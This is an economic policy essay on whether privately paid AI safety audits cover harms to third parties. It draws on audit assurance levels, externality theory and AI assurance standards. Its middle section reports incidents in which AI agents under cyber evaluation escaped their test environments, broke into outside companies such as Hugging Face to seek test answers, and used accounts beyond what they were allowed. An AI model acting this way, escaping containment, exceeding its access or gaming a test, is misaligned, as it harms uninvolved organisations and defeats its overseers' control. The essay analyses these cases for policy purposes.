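# Whether Market Demand for AI Safety Auditing Covers Risks Borne by Third Parties

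## What an AI safety audit is, who buys it and who can be harmed

In an AI safety audit, an outside organisation checks an AI developer's safety claims, systems and working practices against a stated standard. The auditor uses information that the public cannot see, such as internal test results and interviews with staff. Company accounts, aircraft and food have had outside checks of this sort for decades. AI safety audits are new and mostly voluntary, although some laws and bills would make them compulsory.

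A voluntary audit happens only if someone is willing to pay for it. AI developers, the businesses that use their systems and the insurers that cover both can all have reasons to pay. But AI systems can also harm people who did not buy or agree to anything, and it is an open question whether the audits that the paying parties want for their own benefit would also protect these people.

### What the auditor receives, does and delivers

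*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description of what an AI safety audit could be. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so the proposal comes partly from people who would carry out the audits. The paper covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best in existence.

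An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or tends to deceive its users. An audit may include dozens of evaluations, and it also covers the organisation. It examines who can stop a release, whether anyone ran checks before the last release, and whether customers use the same model that the auditor tested. A certificate is a short public statement that the developer met a named standard at a certain date. It contains far less information than the audit, and it goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their systems all the time.

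What an audit can show depends largely on the standard the auditor applies. Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. An adequacy assessment is a judgment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep the risk acceptable.

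Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, even a light audit gives the auditor more access than an ordinary user has: several versions of the model, the ability to switch off safety filters, an organisation chart and some internal documents. A deeper audit adds training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of release decisions and reports of past incidents. The auditor runs its own tests, tries to make the safeguards fail (red-teaming), repeats a sample of the developer's tests, and compares written policy with what staff describe. It then writes a report giving the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and its confidence in them. The developer can correct factual errors and fix faults before publication. The developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full report, while the public may get only a summary.

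The authors grade that confidence in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, through the interface that software uses to reach it, plus selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
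| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of the key systems, logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Trouble in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

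They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted a review by the evaluation organisation METR of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach even AAL-1. Most outside testers had only the access available to any member of the public.

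An AAL-1 audit also provides little information about the company as a whole. A developer usually runs many models at once, including research prototypes and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier system at the same company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

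### Who pays

The buyer of an audit is whoever pays for it. A developer may buy one to find faults before they cause incidents, or to reassure cautious customers. A bank or a hospital may buy one before it builds on a model, and an insurer may buy one before it prices a policy. Charities and governments can pay on behalf of people who would never commission an audit themselves. For example, the British and American governments' AI institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

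In "buyer-paid" auditing, the buyer may be the developer, which buys an audit of itself, or the developer's customer, which buys the AI. Who the buyer is affects what the auditor checks. A developer would like a result it can publish, which gives the auditor an incentive to produce a favorable one. A customer wants to know how the system will perform in its own business. The party that pays the auditor may not bear the final cost. A developer can recover the audit fee through its prices, and a large customer can insist that the developer pay for an audit.

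Developers, customers, investors and insurers are the contracting parties, which means they can set terms with one another. A customer that worries about a risk can ask for a test, a warranty or a lower price, or buy from someone else.

### Who can be harmed

A third party is someone an AI system can harm who has not contracted for the system. (Confusingly, writers on auditing often call the auditor a "third party" too.) The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview with the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the example of pedestrians who share the street with self-driving cars. The passenger chose the car and the company wants their repeat business, but the pedestrian has no such relationship with the company.

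Economists call the pedestrian's injury an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it and that the price does not reflect. If a subscriber uses a chatbot to write convincing fraud messages, the subscription fee does not include the victims' losses. Some beneficial externalities are public goods, which many people can use without using them up and which are hard to withhold from those who did not pay. One example is a published method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, which every developer can use regardless of who paid to develop it.

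Brundage and colleagues sort the risks an audit should cover by cause: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Sorting them by who bears the loss is more useful for working out who will pay for an audit.

Wrong answers and data leaks mostly hurt customers. A firm whose coding assistant deletes its files notices the damage at once and knows whom to blame. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI has admitted its agents leaked images belonging to 53 of its ChatGPT users. But these failures can also harm other people. A leaked photograph may show someone who has never used the product, and a wrong answer given to a doctor can injure a patient, though the hospital using the product has its own reasons to be careful. Children who use chatbots are formally users,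 but they are hardly in a position to negotiate.

Discrimination in hiring mostly harms third parties. The employer buys the screening software, and the rejected applicant has no contract with its developer and usually cannot see how it ranked the candidates. The law may make the employer pay for some of the harm. Without that liability, an employer that fills its vacancies may never notice that the software passed over good candidates.

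In cyberattacks on outsiders, the interests of customers and victims can be directly opposed, because the attacker may be a paying customer who would prefer that the safeguards fail. The same conflict can arise when a system helps someone make biological weapons, but the stakes are much larger, and the victims could live in countries where the developer sells nothing. Loss of control, in which people can no longer monitor or correct a system or the system resists their efforts, could hurt the developer and its customers too, but they would be a small part of everyone harmed. Saying that harm in all these cases falls "mostly" on third parties is a judgement about typical events, since nobody has measured the shares.

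### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models, which ran with reduced safeguards for the test, included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. They got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that no human directed the attack (Zick, 2026).

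Hugging Face detected an intrusion by an AI agent before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the agent as autonomous and of unknown origin. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

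The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It also advised its users to change their access tokens, which left them with a little of the work. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the models opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of the other companies involved was Modal Labs. Porcaro called the known loss of data "fairly benign". Neither OpenAI's account nor Hugging Face's gives a monetary figure for the damage.

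Hugging Face appears to have been a third party to the test. It did not know about the experiment, so it could not have set terms for it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did thank OpenAI for working with the company on "other topics" as well, but neither company mentions a contract covering the test in its account. Zick describes Hugging Face as "an uninvolved third party" and quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called costs of this kind "a classic externality". The prototype had no customers, so no buyer could have asked for an audit of it.

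Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. Delangue instead asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs reported them in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers, according to the Russian-language article *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

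Others did go to court. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI on 29 September. California's attorney general followed on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the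 claims.

After the damage had occurred, OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers, including METR, and committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. The disclosure served as a public good, since Anthropic learned where to look from a competitor's published account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, and in the worst case to several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic reached at first had noticed nothing. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts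 to find four models*. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, as CTV News reported. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies in May.

People who do not know that a system has harmed them cannot complain, sue or ask for an audit. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, safety testing itself caused the harm, and both cases involved the same outside evaluation company, Irregular.

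### How much assurance is enough

Under the usual economic standard, there is enough auditing when spending another dollar on it would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, counting everyone's losses. A private buyer applies the same rule but counts only its own losses. The private share is the fraction of the expected harm that reaches those who decide how much auditing to buy, whether directly or through lawsuits and lost business. For catastrophes such as a biological attack, where nobody can estimate the expected harm well, regulators may prefer to set a fixed limit on risk. There is then enough auditing when it gives good grounds for believing that the developer stays below that limit.

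What audits cover matters as well as how much auditing is bought. A bank could pay for a thorough check of how a model reads loan documents and learn nothing about whether the developer can contain its prototypes. For each harm that falls mainly on outsiders, it therefore matters whether a check bought for selfish reasons also covers it. Sometimes it will, because the same failure can hurt both the buyer and outsiders. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and a company that wants to protect its own network has a reason to pay for better containment even if it ignores the risk to Hugging Face.

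## How much auditing private buyers would choose to pay for

Economists usually draw on *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) to explain why a company would pay to have itself checked. The paper starts with an owner who runs a company and then sells part of it to outside investors. Before the sale, the owner pays the full cost of a grand office. After selling 80% of the shares, the owner loses only 20 cents of each dollar spent on it and the investors lose the rest, so the owner will probably spend more. The investors know this and offer less for the shares.

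The lower price gives the owner a reason to buy an audit. An outside accountant limits what the owner can take, so investors pay more for the shares, and the owner keeps the difference. Jensen and Meckling call the cost of the audit a bonding cost if the owner pays it and a monitoring cost if the investors do. The owner bears the full cost in both cases, because investors who expect to pay for monitoring subtract the cost from the price they offer. The owner also receives the full gain, and so has good reason to buy as much auditing as is worth its cost. This result assumes a competitive share market, investors who judge the effects of monitoring without bias, and a contract that makes their rights clear.

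An AI developer is in much the same position with its customers. A bank that suspects a model of leaking client records will pay less for it or go elsewhere, and a developer that can prove the model doesn't leak them gets the sale. Jensen and Meckling wrote about perks and shareholders, but their reasoning applies to anyone who can set a price in advance, and only to them. Investors are compensated for an owner who bears only a fifth of the cost of the perks, because they paid less for their shares. If somebody else's AI agent breaks into a company, that company has had no chance to offset the risk by paying less.

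### Harm that the price leaves out

The economist Arthur Pigou had described the outsider's position half a century earlier in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person provides a paid service to another and incidentally harms other people who cannot make anyone compensate them. Business owners care about their own return on an investment, which Pigou called the private net product. The social net product also includes the investment's effects on everyone else. Where the two differ, self-interest leads to too much investment in activities that harm outsiders and too little in those that benefit them.

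Pigou found a similar gap between people who do have a contract. A tenant farmer near the end of a lease has little reason to improve land that will soon go back to the landlord, and often wears it out. Leases, and later Acts of Parliament, partly solved this by making landlords compensate departing tenants for their improvements. An AI developer has no contract with the strangers its system might harm, so there are no terms that the parties or a legislature could change in this way.

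The developer pays the whole fee for a safety audit, but much of the benefit may go to people who never hear of it. Pigou worried about investments of this kind. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues apply his argument to advanced AI, which they think could severely harm "unconsenting third parties". They also compared who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, including aircraft safety, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in concentrated industries with a high "criticality" score, which combines possible harm to outsiders with uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information. This fits Pigou's argument but is weak evidence for it, because the score includes factors other than harm to outsiders and the study did not measure whether the audits worked.

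### A worked example

How far private buyers fall short depends on their private share and how quickly further auditing stops being useful. The figures in this example are invented and show only how these two factors interact.

Suppose a developer's systems cause an expected L = $500 million a year of harm that auditing could prevent. Spending x million dollars a year on audits and on fixing what they find prevents a fraction 1 − e^(−x/10) of this harm. The first $10 million prevents 63% of it, and the next $10 million prevents 63% of what remains.

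The buyer bears a share s of the harm, so its total cost is the audit bill plus its share of the remaining harm, or x + sL·e^(−x/10). This cost is lowest at x = 10 ln(sL/10), where one more dollar of auditing saves the buyer exactly one dollar.

| Private share | Buyer spends per year | Harm prevented | Harm left | Spending plus harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less | nothing | 0% | $500m | $500m |
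| 5% | $9.2m | 60% | $200m | $209m |
| 10% | $16.1m | 80% | $100m | $116m |
| 50% | $32.2m | 96% | $20m | $52m |
| 100% | $39.1m | 98% | $10m | $49m |

A buyer that bears all the harm counts everyone's losses, so the bottom row shows the right amount of auditing for society as a whole. A buyer that bears a tenth of the harm spends $23 million less. That $23 million would have prevented $90 million of harm but saved the buyer only $9 million. A buyer that bears 2% or less of the harm buys no auditing, because even the first dollar spent would save it no more than a dollar.

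Audit spending is a poor guide to the harm that remains. When the private share falls from 100% to 10%, the buyer's spending drops by a little more than half, but the remaining harm rises tenfold. Someone who looked only at audit budgets could therefore overestimate how well private demand limits harm.

For almost any curve, a buyer that bears less of the harm never buys more of the same auditing, and it may stop while another dollar of auditing would still prevent more than a dollar of harm. The exact figures depend on the curve. If audits were a tenth as productive, so that spending $x million a year prevented a fraction 1 − e^(−x/100) of the harm, the right amount of auditing would be $161 million a year, which would prevent 80% of the harm. A buyer that bears 10% of the harm would buy none.

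A different curve can also remove the shortfall. Suppose the only audit on offer costs $20 million and prevents 90% of the harm. A buyer who would bear more than about 4.4% of the harm will buy it, and outsiders will be as safe as if the buyer bore all the harm. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2007) makes the same point about vaccination. People who want a vaccine enough for their own sake will get it anyway, so paying them for the benefit to others may change nothing.

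The example also assumes that the buyer cares only about average losses. Many companies also dislike uncertainty and would pay extra to reduce it. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), who favour auditing, insurance and purchasing rules as ways to govern AI, express this as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X). The risk-adjusted value of an AI investment (RAV) is its expected return, E(X), minus the variability of that return, σ(X), multiplied by the company's dislike of risk, λ. A cautious company will therefore buy more auditing than the table suggests, though Tomei and colleagues think λ falls when there is a lot of hype about AI. The expected return is the company's own, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

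A developer may also buy an audit because it helps sell the product. If a good report brings in $20 million of extra profit, the developer will pay for it even if its private share is zero. It will then choose the audit that its customers find most convincing.

### Which risks the buyer pays to have tested

So far we have assumed that every dollar of auditing reduces the harm to everyone by the same proportion. Real buyers also choose what to test, and that choice can matter more than how much they spend.

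Suppose customers suffer $50 million of the same $500 million in harm, and the developer bears all of that through lost business. Outsiders suffer the other $450 million, and the developer bears none of it. The private share is still 10%. If the same tests prevent both kinds of harm, the developer spends $16.1 million and $100 million of harm remains, as in the table.

Now suppose that each group needs its own tests, and that each set of tests follows the original curve. The developer still spends $16.1 million, all of it on tests for customers. These prevent $40 million of harm to customers and none to outsiders, so $460 million of harm remains. If the customers' tests also catch the failures behind half of the outsiders' harm, $280 million remains. The developer's audit budget is the same whatever the overlap, so the budget alone cannot show whether outsiders benefit.

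Private demand for auditing helps outsiders when the same failure threatens both them and the buyer, and the buyer's fix protects both. Containment is probably the best example, because an agent that cannot leave its test environment cannot break into the developer's network or anyone else's. Model theft is similar, because the developer loses a valuable product and the thieves may remove the safeguards that protected other people.

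Even here the overlap is incomplete. A customer will mostly want a test of the version it is buying, with the usual safeguards on. The models that broke into Hugging Face had reduced safeguards, and they included a prototype with no customers. Customers may also accept a fix that protects only themselves. A bank could block an agent from its own payment system and not care whether the agent can still reach the rest of the internet.

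Other tests do little for the buyer. A hospital that wants help with paperwork gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some audits could make the product worse for the buyer. If an audit leads the developer to make the model refuse more requests about hacking, the model becomes less useful to attackers, but also to security firms that use it for legitimate work.

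### The case that private demand is enough

Stein and colleagues infer the need for government intervention directly from the existence of externalities. Buchanan and Stubblebine argued in *Externality* (1962) that this does not follow. In their view, an externality matters for policy only if the people it affects would gain more from a change than the person who has to make it would lose. They called such an externality Pareto-relevant. If an externality is not Pareto-relevant, it still affects outsiders, but intervention cannot improve matters.

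Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II* illustrates this with an enthusiastic gardener whose flowers please the whole street. A delighted neighbour gives the gardener $20, but the gardener plants no more flowers, having already planted about as much as they want.

The same can happen with audits. Suppose that in the worked example auditors run out of useful tests after $15 million a year. A buyer with a 10% private share would have spent $16.1 million, so it buys all the useful tests. A buyer that bore all the harm would do the same. A subsidy or a legal requirement would therefore add cost without adding useful tests, even though outsiders receive nine-tenths of the benefit without paying for it.

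Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, used this argument against new cybersecurity regulation. A serious attack on a bank would cost the bank enormous sums, so it already has strong reasons to take precautions. Dourado suspected that once companies had taken every precaution worth taking for their own sake, further precautions would add little benefit for everyone else. He cited surveys in which executives gave security a high priority, and an estimate that companies invested too much in it. He accepted that regulated utilities might be different, and that companies can still choose badly when their options differ by large steps.

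The surveys are weak evidence, since executives can give security a high priority and still spend too little to protect other people. Dourado made a better argument, that advocates of regulation rarely named a worthwhile precaution that companies were neglecting. If nobody knows what else to do, the problem is ignorance rather than weak incentives, although a company with more to lose has more reason to find out what would work.

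The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), took the opposite view, warning that externalities may lead even rational companies to underinvest in security. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, thought there was still "substantial homework" to do before regulators could correct such failures. So the question is unsettled even in cybersecurity, where companies have been buying protection for decades.

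In AI, one neglected precaution was searching old test records for break-ins, which Anthropic could have done before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. Ignorance was probably at least part of the problem, since Anthropic learned from the disclosure what to look for. Companies can buy too little auditing even against risks to themselves. If OpenAI's agents got into its own critical systems, as California alleges, the company failed to contain them despite having a selfish reason to do so.

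*Irrelevant Internalities, Irrelevant Externalities, and Irrelevant Anxieties* (Haddock, 2003) suggests another way private demand could be enough. Millions of people like knowing that Oregon has great forests, but most of them care only a little. If the few who care most pay for as much forest as they want, everyone else already has all the forest they would have paid for, and nobody has to collect money from millions of people. In the same way, a few banks and cloud companies with a lot to lose from rogue agents might pay for containment tests thorough enough for everybody.

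Haddock's argument depends on some people caring much more than others, and on those people being able to find whoever they need to deal with. It also requires enforceable property rights, so he excludes cases such as poaching. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers seems closer to poaching than to the cases he includes. In a biological attack, almost everyone has a great deal to lose. Any small group's stake is a small part of the total, so the amount of auditing that suits them could be far too little for everyone else.

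### Why outsiders cannot easily pay for audits themselves

If outsiders want more auditing than the buyer would choose, they could in principle offer to pay for it. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, and Dourado illustrates it with a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. Suppose only the rancher may build a fence, and it would cost less than the damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damaged crops, the rancher will build the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay the rancher to build it. The crops are safe either way, as long as the two can bargain cheaply and both know their rights.

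Such deals do happen. The economist Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and farmers and found that farmers routinely pay for pollination. Economists had cited beekeeping as an example of market failure because they believed beekeepers got nothing for pollinating nearby orchards.

A developer and a company at risk could make the same sort of deal. If a $1 million audit would save the company $3 million in expected losses, any payment from the company to the developer between those sums would leave both better off. But they would have to know about each other. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running the test, and OpenAI had no plan to attack Hugging Face. Before an accident, the future victims are members of a very large population, each with a small chance of being harmed.

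Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of one cent, which is too small to be worth an email to the developer. A hundred million such people have a combined expected loss of $1 million, enough to pay for a useful audit. But each of them would do best to let the others pay, because an audit that made the system safer would also protect those who had not contributed.

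Organising the parties is also expensive. Dourado points out that N parties need N(N − 1)/2 contracts if each must contract with every other. For a thousand companies, that is 499,500 contracts. If one company contracts with all the others, 999 are enough, but someone still has to set up the arrangement and persuade the others to join.

Paying developers to make their systems safer could also give them a reason to let those systems look dangerous first. And even if one developer accepts a payment, the victims are still exposed to risks from all the others.

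Dourado argues that when bargaining costs are high, a business will often do the bargaining for everyone. Smokers and non-smokers in a bar cannot negotiate over every cigarette, but the owner can set a rule. Both groups are customers, so the owner has a reason to choose the rule they value most. The closest equivalent in AI would be a cloud company that sells access to models and also hosts the businesses those models might attack. It would lose customers if an attack succeeded, so its private share would be higher than that of a company that only sold models. But people cannot opt out of a pandemic the way non-smokers can choose another bar, and many do not know which companies hold their data.

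Informal rules can work too. In Shasta County, California, ranchers and their neighbours mostly ignore the law on straying cattle and rely on gossip and, if that fails, retaliation. Hugging Face responded to OpenAI in a slightly similar way, asking for records and computing power instead of going to court. Dourado thinks such arrangements work best when people expect to keep dealing with each other. Two AI companies might expect that, but a fraud victim and the developer of the chatbot that wrote the fraudulent message probably will not.

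Coase did not expect private deals to solve every problem either. He thought government regulation might do better when smoke affects a very large number of people. He also warned that regulation has its own costs, and that doing nothing is sometimes cheaper.

### Product-safety marks and frontier AI

The safety mark of UL, a testing company that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, has a good reputation even though manufacturers pay for the tests. People worry that this kind of payment would create a conflict of interest in AI auditing. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) attributes UL's reputation to the fact that the people who buy the products are usually the ones the products could hurt. These buyers want the mark to be reliable, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for serious tests. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who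 never agreed to it. Weil's example is a rogue model that attacks a company but does no direct harm to its own developer or user. He concludes that customer demand is too weak to produce enough safety.

UL's safety tests also protect people other than the buyer. A faulty heater can kill a tenant whose landlord chose it, or burn down the house next door. The tests may protect these people partly because the same fault threatens the buyer's property.

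This makes Weil's argument stronger for some AI risks than for others. It is weakest for wrong answers and deleted files, because customers suffer directly and have good reason to ask for tests. It is strongest for deliberate misuse, where the person using the system may want the safeguards to fail. Containment is somewhere in between. Weil notes that better security, containment and monitoring reduce both the losses that insurers can cover and the catastrophes that they cannot, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example. He is arguing for compulsory insurance, but some of these precautions also protect developers and customers, who therefore have some reason to pay for them voluntarily. They may still buy too little. In the worked example, a buyer with a 10% private share left ten times too much harm even when every test protected everyone.

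Cars are a useful comparison because pedestrians are not part of the sale. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Weil attributes this to the law. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry insurance for harm to others, so insurers lose money when a driver they cover injures a pedestrian.

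## What business customers pay to have checked

The British government has tried to count the companies that sell AI assurance, its term for any way of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and telling other people the result. The term covers staff training courses and programs that test chatbots, as well as safety audits. The government's figures give some idea of what businesses buy.

In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, employed about 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added. Their revenue was higher, because gross value added excludes what they spent on goods and services from other companies. The older cybersecurity assurance market was worth nearly £4 billion.

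Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. They contributed £360 million of the total, and their number had grown quickly from the 17 that an earlier government study found in 2023. The largest group was AI developers, with 225 firms. Another 182 were diversified businesses that sell assurance among other things, and 33 were companies that use AI and do the work in-house.

The government repeated the figure of 524 in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) but also counted 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so the size of the market depends heavily on the definition. It described independent providers as a relatively small part of the market and said the quality of their work was unclear. The trade body techUK was still using the 2024 figures in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026).

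These firms sell advice, training, help with internal procedures, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. In 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. Very little of the £1.01 billion can have gone to safety audits of frontier developers, which, according to Brundage and colleagues, had barely begun by January 2026.

### Why businesses buy

Most buyers of AI assurance want to protect their reputation, according to the economic analysis behind DSIT's report. The business leaders DSIT consulted talked mainly about physical, economic and psychological harm, which can damage a company's reputation.

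Companies' concern for their reputation can help third parties. An employer whose recruitment software discriminates may get bad publicity even if the rejected applicants never do business with it, but only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the employer. DSIT held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who worried about a limited range of risks. It concluded that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter most.

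DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Almost all were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% with bias audits and 35% with red-teaming. Bias audits mostly protect job applicants and other people a system evaluates, and red-teaming can expose weak safeguards against misuse. A company that knows about a check may not pay for it, but it is unlikely to ask for one it has never heard of.

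Frontier Economics, the consultancy that measured the market for DSIT, thinks businesses buy less assurance than they could. In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, it names positive externalities as one of four main barriers, along with unequal information, uncertainty about the AI market and poor coordination. This conclusion is consistent with the argument that buyers ignore benefits to outsiders, but it is not an independent test of that argument because Frontier relied partly on economic theory to identify the barriers.

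A newer survey, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), covers only AI security. It is based on answers from 50 providers between November 2025 and January 2026. The reason providers gave most often for strong client interest was protection against data breaches. They also often mentioned service disruption, attacks through suppliers and regulation. They said clients with little interest had other priorities, underestimated the danger or thought they were already safe. These answers come from a small group of sellers, who may be quick to think that customers underestimate the danger.

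Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system, was the dominant service. It can also protect outsiders, because a criminal who takes over a company's AI agent may use it against other people. But penetration testers look for ways into a system, so a client could pay for a thorough test and still not know whether its own agent would find a way out, as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did.

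Some evaluations are narrower still. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that parts of the present system grew out of companies' efforts to market new models with scores on coding and mathematics tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view of the world" and leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary.

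Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it benefits if clients find other evaluations inadequate. Syphard's examples, such as insecure code and erratic answers, are mostly problems for the customer. If he is right, many evaluations miss things that buyers have selfish reasons to care about, and externalities can't explain that part of the shortfall.

### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

A business customer can ask a supplier for a standard report or certificate instead of commissioning its own audit. The supplier can show the same document to many customers. Suppliers of AI systems use documents such as SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and AIUC-1 certificates.

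A SOC 2 report describes how well a supplier protects the data and systems that its clients rely on. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Limebear explains in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, that SOC 2 covers infrastructure and processes but not how an AI behaves. The clients benefit most, but the people whose details are in the clients' files also benefit, even if they have never heard of the supplier.

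ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it, under nine objectives. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy and a risk assessment, and to assess its system's effect on individuals, groups or society if that effect could be large. Certification is voluntary and usually lasts three years, with annual checks.

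The impact assessment appears to cover third parties, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation itself, whereas the draft European standard prEN 18286 concerns risk to people outside the company that provides the AI. Both descriptions of ISO/IEC 42001 can be right, because a company might carefully record how its system could hurt third parties and then decide how much to do about it based on its own interests.

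A certificate confirms that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. It does not confirm that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. A recruitment company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its software rejects good applicants because of their sex.

The AIUC-1 standard is a better test of whether commercial demand covers risks to third parties, because one of its six parts, called Society, is about harm to the public. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. It applies to AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's booking.

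LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version. Limebear counts 51, supported by 130 more detailed controls, half of which are optional. The table sorts LatticeFlow AI's 49 requirements by who would suffer most directly if the supplier failed to meet them. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and some entries could reasonably go in a different column.

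| What the supplier has checked | Mostly protects the customer or supplier | Protects both | Mostly protects third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Clients' data and the systems they rely on | Personal details in clients' files | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, leadership, risks to the organisation | Controls on data and on each stage of a system's life | Assessment of large effects on individuals, groups or society |
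| AIUC-1: Data & Privacy (7 requirements) | Rules on using customer data; trade secrets | Leaks of personal data; copying of protected works | Nothing |
| AIUC-1: Security (9) | Scraping of the supplier's service; leaks of technical details | Attempts to hijack the agent; unauthorised actions | Nothing |
| AIUC-1: Safety (12) | Off-topic answers; risks that the customer defines | Bias, deception and dangerous advice | Nothing |
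| AIUC-1: Reliability (4) | Invented answers | Unauthorised use of software tools | Nothing |
| AIUC-1: Accountability (15) | Plans for customers' losses; checks on model providers | Activity logs; telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Nothing |
| AIUC-1: Society (2) | Nothing | Nothing | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |

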